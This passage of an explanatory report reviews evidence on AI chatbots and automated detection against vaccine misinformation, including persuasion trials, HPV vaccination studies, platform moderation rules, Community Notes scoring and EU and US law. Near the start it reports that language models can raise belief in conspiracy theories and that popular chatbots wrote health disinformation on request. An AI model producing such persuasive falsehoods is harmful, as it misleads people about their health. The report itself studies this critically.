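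A chatbot can also do harm by being too reassuring. If it tells a parent that seizures after the MMR shot are a myth, it is wrong, because they do happen in very rare cases. A parent who has already refused a vaccine has more reason to resist a correction than somebody rating headlines for a survey, because accepting it means admitting they put their child at risk.

### Arguing with believers

A fact check gives every reader the same text, but a chatbot can respond to one person's reasons. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested this on 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it that convinced them, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, for example from 80% sure to 64% sure, and the drop was still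 there two months later. It occurred even among people with deeply held beliefs, and belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell.

A control group chatted with the AI about an unrelated topic, so talking to a chatbot can't by itself explain the result. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the AI as true and one as misleading. Costello and colleagues have since posted what they call a "data-only correction archive", and its description still gives the reduction as about 20%.

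They argue that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy beliefs may have failed because the counterevidence was too weak or too general. That is plausible, but nobody in this experiment read a good written rebuttal instead, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a tailored conversation from the effect of reading good evidence. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) have since applied the approach to theories about events that are still developing, which are closer to a new vaccine rumour, in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*.

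According to He and colleagues' summary, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that models were as good at raising belief in conspiracy theories as at lowering it. A campaigner could therefore use the same kind of conversation to convince people of the myth that vaccines cause autism. Several popular chatbots wrote health disinformation on request in late 2025.

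These volunteers had all agreed to discuss their beliefs with an AI, whereas someone who posts an anti-vaccine tweet hasn't asked for a reply. Dhanuka, Poddar and Ghosh (2025), in *Utilising Large Language Models for Generating Effective Counter Arguments to Anti-Vaccine Tweets*, studied what such a reply should say. One tweet claimed that a vaccine could only have appeared so quickly if the virus was man-made. Asked only for a counterargument, GPT-4o-mini explained that mRNA research had been going on for years. When the prompt also listed the tweet's worries (a hidden plot and rushed testing), the answer covered the clinical trials too.

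Four people, two of them vaccine-hesitant, compared the two kinds of reply to 100 tweets, and Dhanuka and colleagues conclude that listing the worries produces better replies. But they asked the raters which reply was better and did not measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind. Two hesitant raters are also too few to represent hesitant people in general. The paper cites earlier research which found that contradicting a vaccine myth often fails, and that describing what happens to unvaccinated children works better. A rebuttal could therefore score well for accuracy and completeness without persuading anyone.

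### A chatbot against a web page

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, ran the comparison that the conspiracy experiment lacked. They recruited 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK whose children were old enough for the HPV vaccine but, as far as the parents knew, had not had it. Some parents got no message. Some spent at least three minutes reading their own government's material on the vaccine. The rest spent three minutes talking with GPT-4o, which was instructed to encourage vaccination in either its usual style or a shorter, chattier one.

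Parents then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to vaccinate the child within a year. The researchers report effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. Compared with no message, d was 0.53 for the written material, 0.48 for the usual chatbot and 0.33 for the chatty one. A d of 0.5 means the average person in one group scores higher than about 69% of the other group.

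In a trial of parents' willingness to have their children vaccinated against HPV, the usual chatbot and the government's written material had effects too similar to tell apart. The more conversational version of the chatbot still had an effect after 15 days, according to ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026). By day 45, only the parents who had read the government's text were still more willing than those who got no message. None of the messages increased the share of parents who said their child had been vaccinated.

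The trial probably overstates how well the written material would work in practice, because few parents would spend three minutes reading a government web page without being paid. In Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026), Sehgal concedes this and says that chatbots are "certainly more interactive". Parents spent longer with the chatbots than with the text. The trial also ended six months before the CDC rewrote its page on autism, so anyone repeating the trial for the MMR vaccine would have to choose the official text more carefully.

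### What happened to actual vaccinations

In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked vaccination records. The study included 2,671 parents of girls in 180 middle school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province. The researchers randomly assigned half the classes to a chatbot and half to the usual local promotion. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and drew its answers from a database that public health experts had checked, which included where to get the vaccine and how to book. Parents could use it for two weeks and got a reminder with the link every four days.

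By the end, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the other group. Most of these parents had only booked. In the chatbot group, 17 girls had been vaccinated, compared with one in the other group, or about one extra vaccination for every 80 parents offered the chatbot. Official records cover only the vaccinations, and parents reported the bookings themselves. Families had to pay for the vaccine, and the version they preferred often had a waiting list of six months or more, so few vaccinations could be expected within two weeks.

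The largest difference between the groups was that 49% of parents with the chatbot consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the others. The chatbot doesn't seem to have done this by changing minds. The share of parents willing to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups. The share with high confidence in the vaccine rose by 5.1 points in the chatbot group and 2.5 points in the other, a difference that could be chance. Parents with the chatbot got slightly better at recognising rumours, from an average of 2.5 correct answers out of four to 2.7. Almost three quarters of the parents were willing from the start, so the chatbot may mainly have prompted people who already wanted the vaccine to do something about it. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated reminders could have had some of this effect on their own.

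| Experiment | Chatbot | Compared with | Outcome | Last measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeVerna and colleagues | GPT-3.5, fixed text | Headlines alone | Telling true headlines from false | Same session |
| He and colleagues | GPT-5.1 with web search | The same people's earlier ratings | Trust in headlines | Same session |
| Costello and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | A chat about something else | Belief in a conspiracy theory | Two months |
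| Sehgal and colleagues | GPT-4o | No message, or written material | Intention to vaccinate, reported vaccination | 45 days |
| Hou and colleagues | GPT-4 with a checked database | Usual promotion | Vaccinations and bookings | Two weeks |

Chatbots did best when they were compared with the weakest alternatives. Only Sehgal and colleagues compared one with good written material that parents had to read, and in that comparison the chatbot had no advantage. The Chinese trial found an increase in vaccinations and the other trial did not. The reminders, the booking information, the two weeks of access and the large number of willing parents who had not yet acted are more likely reasons for this than the length of the conversation, since a typical session in China lasted 2.9 minutes.

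The conspiracy experiment had the longest-lasting effect, but it measured a belief about the world. An intention to vaccinate may not lead to vaccination if people are busy, can't get to the clinic during its opening hours or have a doubtful spouse. None of the five experiments tested whether a chatbot can persuade hesitant parents to accept the MMR vaccine, which is the most urgent question given the American measles outbreaks.

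Maryland Today's *UMD Researchers Will Use AI to Help Boost HPV Vaccine Confidence* describes plans to compare a chatbot with a CDC pamphlet online, then try the chatbot in Baltimore clinics. The Penn researchers want to test chatbots that book appointments, send reminders and contact clinicians. The Chinese results make chatbots with these functions look more promising, but a fair test needs a group of parents who get the same reminders and booking link without a chatbot.

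## Who uses automated detection on health claims, and under what rules?

Most of the posts that detectors scan come from people who, unlike chatbot users, didn't ask for a response. Whoever runs the detector decides what happens next. A platform might delete the post or attach a note to it, while a health department might only want to know what parents are worried about.

### What the platforms do about vaccine claims

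During the pandemic, Meta removed false COVID-19 claims that posed imminent harm. It labelled other false claims and showed them to fewer people, according to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General (2024). The office faulted Meta for not making clear how this applied to vaccines.

Under its *Misinformation* policy, Meta still removes nine kinds of vaccine claim, starting with "Vaccines cause autism". A claim qualifies if public health authorities conclude that it is false and likely to contribute directly to people refusing vaccines. Meta doesn't name the authorities, which matters more now that the CDC has changed its page on autism. The list also includes the claim that getting several vaccines in a short time is dangerous, so a post defending President Trump's order to split the MMR shot could easily break the rule.

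Meta banned Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group that Kennedy once led, in 2022. By November 2026 the group was back on Facebook and Instagram with new accounts that circulated disputed vaccine claims, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Quietly Restores Once-Banned Anti-Vaccine Group as US Loses Measles-Free Status* (2026), which relayed an investigation by The Guardian. In January 2025, Meta had announced that its automated systems would focus on illegal and severe violations, and that it would wait for a user's report before acting on milder ones. Its examples of severe violations did not include vaccine claims.

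Meta is stricter about advertisements. Its *Vaccine Discouragement* rule prohibits ads that discourage vaccination, even if they contain nothing false.

YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* bans content that poses a serious risk of egregious harm by contradicting local health authorities, and gives the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism as an example. At the end of 2024, the policy also used WHO guidance as a standard, but the current version does not. In the US, the example now depends on the CDC, which no longer fully supports calling the claim false. YouTube makes exceptions for personal experiences with vaccines and for campaign speeches, so a video of a politician repeating the myth in a campaign speech can stay online.

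Small differences in wording also decide whether a video breaks this policy. YouTube bans the claim that vaccines contain fetal tissue or other substances missing from the ingredient list. But manufacturers grow the rubella virus for the MMR vaccine in cells descended from those of a fetus aborted in the 1960s, and a video explaining this is accurate. A detector that picks up "vaccine" and "fetal cells" will confuse the accurate explanation with the banned claim.

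| Platform | False vaccine claims | Context added to posts in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Meta removes nine listed kinds | Notes by users |
| YouTube | Removal if they contradict local health authorities | Information panels, and a trial of notes by users |
| TikTok | Ban on harmful medical misinformation | Fact-checkers' labels, and "Footnotes" by users |
| X | No rule of its own since X dropped its COVID-19 policy in November 2022 | Notes by users |

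Outsiders can test enforcement by reporting posts. Science Feedback's *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation* describes a test in which two fact-checking organisations flagged over 300 French and Spanish videos making climate claims to the platforms. YouTube didn't reply, and TikTok limited only a few. Vaccine rules are more specific than climate rules, so the platforms may enforce them better, but the published rules are weak evidence of what users see.

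### Notes that both sides have to like

Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in April 2025. When it announced the change, the company said that the experts had biases of their own, the Associated Press reported. Users now write the corrections. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, adults with accounts in good standing that are more than six months old can write up to 500 characters about a public post, with a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note, and it appears only if people who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful.

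Facebook used to show fewer people the posts that fact-checkers had rated false, but under the new system a note has no effect on how far a post spreads. Notes also can't appear on ads, private posts or messages.

X, which introduced this kind of note, publishes its code, so one can see how software finds agreement between people who usually disagree. It predicts each rating (1 for helpful, 0 for unhelpful) with this formula:

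rating = μ + i(user) + i(note) + f(user) × f(note)

Here μ is the average rating, and i(user) is higher for people who like most notes. The f numbers capture the main division among raters, which the software infers from their past ratings, not from questions about politics. The remaining support is i(note), which must be about 0.4 for the note to appear. Suppose μ is 0.5, each rater has an f of either 1 or −1, and no rater is especially generous.

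| Note | Helpful to raters with f = 1 | Helpful to raters with f = −1 | f(note) | i(note) | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| B | 100% | 40% | 0.3 | 0.2 | No |
| C | 100% | 80% | 0.1 | 0.4 | Yes |

If 90% of the raters had an f of 1, note A would have 90% support and still wouldn't appear. This makes it hard for one camp to take over the system by numbers alone. But a correct note about MMR and autism could end up like note B if enough people on one side believe the myth, because the formula measures agreement, not accuracy.

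By September 2025 more than 70,000 contributors had written 15,000 Community Notes, and Meta had published 6% of them, according to Çıtak (2025), in *Meta expands Community Notes with user alerts*. That is about 900 notes in five months, or six a day, across Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the United States. Some of the unpublished notes were presumably not good enough to publish.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, has doubts about community notes as a defence against harmful falsehoods. Its *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* points to delays, the small number of notes that appear, and the risk that organised groups will game the ratings. The board also advised Meta to leave countries with repressive human rights records out of the initial expansion. Meta is testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, including Nicaragua and Venezuela,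 although it hasn't begun publishing them there. Outside the US, it still pays fact-checkers.

The notes that do appear on X seem to be mostly accurate. A team led from the University of California San Diego checked a random sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines from the first year after December 2022. The reviewers included a virologist and an infectious-disease doctor, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024) reports that the reviewers judged 97% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% (one note) inaccurate. About half cited highly credible sources, and 7% cited poor ones.

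The study, published in JAMA, found 657 Community Notes on the subject but didn't count the false posts that never got one, so its result is closer to a measure of precision than of recall. The researchers also couldn't examine how the notes affected people's beliefs, as one of them, Mark Dredze, acknowledged in PatientEngagementHIT's *Community notes effectively targets medical misinformation on X*.

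Language models could supply more notes. In July 2025 X began a pilot in which outside developers' programs propose notes and people still rate them. In an experiment published in 2024, Soham De and colleagues had a model combine several users' draft notes into one. Participants preferred the combined note to the best human one about three quarters of the time, but that doesn't show the combined notes were more accurate, and the experiment wasn't about vaccines in particular. EvoNote, the system that drafts corrections to health posts, needs about two minutes per post, so writing is no longer the slow part. Machine-drafted notes would still have to wait for human ratings, and if there were many, each might get fewer. A well-written but wrong note would also pass if it pleased raters on both sides.

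### Finding a rumour in order to answer it

Health agencies and fact-checkers mostly use automated detection to decide what to answer. During the pandemic, the WHO ran EARS (Early AI-supported Response with Social Listening), which sorted public posts from about 30 countries by topic and displayed the trends. Staff then decided whether a rise in questions about, for example, fertility called for a leaflet, a press briefing or no response. Full Fact, the British charity that tested chatbots on news claims, builds similar tools for fact-checkers. The tools pick out checkable claims in newspapers, broadcasts and online posts, and match them with previously checked claims. A fact-checker then chooses which ones to investigate and writes the verdict.

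Small health departments often have no automated detection tools. In *Navigating misinformation and political polarization of COVID-19*, officials in Milwaukee County, Wisconsin, described how hard it was to monitor social media while residents were asking them about trackers in the vaccine.

A detector that makes too many errors to be used for removing posts can still be acceptable for social listening. Suppose a town's residents write 10,000 posts about vaccines a week, and a rumour starts about a bad batch at one clinic. The detector catches half of the posts that repeat the rumour and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

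| | Posts repeating the rumour | Rumour posts flagged | Other posts flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 20 | 10 | 200 | 210 |
| Week 2 | 400 | 200 | 192 | 392 |

In week 2 the number of flags nearly doubles. A nurse who reads 50 of the flagged posts will find that about 25 name the same clinic. The nurse can then phone the clinic and post an answer that afternoon. If the same detector deleted posts instead, it would remove 192 harmless ones and leave 200 copies of the rumour online.

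The health department can even correct its count for the detector's mistakes:

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

For week 2, this gives (0.0392 − 0.02) / (0.5 − 0.02) = 0.04, or 400 posts, which is correct. The formula does not restore the 192 people's posts. It also needs accurate error rates and fails for rare rumours. If the department believed the false positive rate was 2.1% instead of 2%, its estimate for week 1 would be zero.

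Tracking trends can also help agencies time their responses. Yousefinaghani, Dara and colleagues (2023), in *Credibility of vaccine-related content on Twitter during COVID-19 pandemic*, used machine learning to find misleading tweets and saw them surge around big announcements such as emergency approvals. Agencies can therefore prepare answers before such announcements. Monitoring can also reveal false claims by people who support vaccination. In tweets from a British region with low vaccine uptake, *COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy* (2022) found that some people encouraging vaccination gave false figures comparing the blood clot risks of the AstraZeneca vaccine and the contraceptive pill.

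Listening also has drawbacks. A public denial can introduce a rumour to people who had never heard it, so someone has to judge whether the rumour has spread far enough to need a response. Residents may also dislike a government reading their posts, even public ones, particularly if they think it will pass names to the platforms. Counting topics without storing names would remove much of that worry.

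### European duties and American limits

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year whether their services harm public health, among other risks, and to take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. The European Commission can fine platforms that don't comply up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The law doesn't make false claims about vaccines illegal or require platforms to delete them.

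The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms must also give users reasons when they remove a post or reduce its reach, and they can't leave the decision on a user's complaint entirely to software. US federal law gives users no comparable rights.

This approach has the advantage of making companies show their error rates while leaving individual verdicts to them. But "risk to public health" is vague, and a company afraid of a fine may delete too much. It is also hard to know how much a company must do to comply. QUT, an Australian university, noted that the EU was already investigating the effectiveness of X's notes when Meta announced that it would copy them. The €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X in December 2025 concerned other duties, such as giving researchers access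 to data.

In the US, the First Amendment protects most false statements from government punishment, and the Supreme Court has treated a platform's choices about what to show as protected expression. The government can't order Facebook to delete the myth that vaccines cause autism, or to keep it up. It is less clear whether officials may ask a platform to remove a post. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users claimed that the White House, the CDC and other agencies had pressed platforms to suppress posts, including ones about COVID-19 vaccines. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against them because they lacked standing, meaning the right to bring the case. They hadn't shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the restrictions or were likely to cause more. The Court therefore did not decide when a request becomes coercion.

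The Trump administration has since turned against moderation. In an executive order of January 20, 2025, Trump accused the previous government of censoring Americans under the guise of fighting misinformation, and barred federal staff from unconstitutionally restricting speech or using federal money to do so. That spring the National Science Foundation cancelled grants for misinformation research, and the National Institutes of Health ended many on vaccine hesitancy. In December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans it accused of promoting censorship, including Thierry Breton, who had championed the Digital Services Act as an EU commissioner, and Imran Ahmed, whose organisation campaigns against anti-vaccine influencers.

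The CDC's autism page is the strongest argument for keeping officials away from moderation. If the government could tell platforms which health claims to delete, Kennedy's department would now be choosing them. But cancelling research doesn't protect anyone's speech, and it makes it harder to learn which labels work or how many harmless posts detectors flag. Punishing people abroad for wanting more moderation is also government pressure, but toward less moderation.

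### A ladder of uses

The more serious a flag's consequences for the person who wrote the post, the more accurate it needs to be. The precision figures below are judgements, not legal requirements. The fourth column shows the highest rate of false flags a detector could have and still reach that precision, if 0.3% of posts were misinformation and it caught 95% of them.

| Use | What a wrong flag does | Precision needed | Wrong flags allowed per 100,000 harmless posts | Human review |
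|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert to staff | Wastes a little time | 5% | 5,400 | Staff read a sample and decide whether to respond |
| Context note | Prompts a needless draft | 50% | 290 | People approve every note before it appears |
| Reduced reach | Hides a legitimate post from most readers | 90% | 32 | A person checks within hours, and the author gets a reason and an appeal |
| Removal | Silences the author | 99% | 3 | A person judges each new post first, and software removes only copies |

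Even a modest detector can be good enough for alerts, despite the low base rate. For notes, the people who approve them matter more than the software. They need to check the wording as well as the claim, since the BMJ objected largely to what a "missing context" label implied.

People may never notice that a platform has reduced the reach of their post, and they can't appeal a mistake they don't know about. Reduced reach makes most sense as a temporary measure while a person checks a post that is spreading fast. Outside the US, Meta's fact-checkers can still trigger it.

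Removal suits a short list of clearly false claims that could kill someone, such as advice to drink bleach. Even with a short list, mistakes affect people who need the information. *Meta Must Stop Silencing Reproductive Health Information* (Pinsof and York, 2026) reports that on Meta's platforms, simply discussing prescription drugs, abortion care or one's own medical history can lead to removals and account restrictions. Removing too much can also increase the suspicion behind the myths. Devex reported that as Facebook stepped up its fight against vaccine misinformation during the pandemic, its policy manager Sarah Shirazyan warned that if all vaccine debate vanished, "people will feel there is something conspiratorial going on".

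Showing that a detector is accurate enough for removal is also very hard. To be 95% confident that it wrongly flags fewer than 3 in 100,000 harmless posts, a tester would have to run it on about 100,000 of them without an error. The Brazilian WhatsApp test set has 664. Testers can easily get a large enough sample by using comments written before the pandemic. The lowest false-positive rate from that method, after retraining, was 0.2%, or 200 in 100,000. That would be good enough for suggesting notes, but it is about six times too high for reducing reach and nearly seventy times too high for removal.
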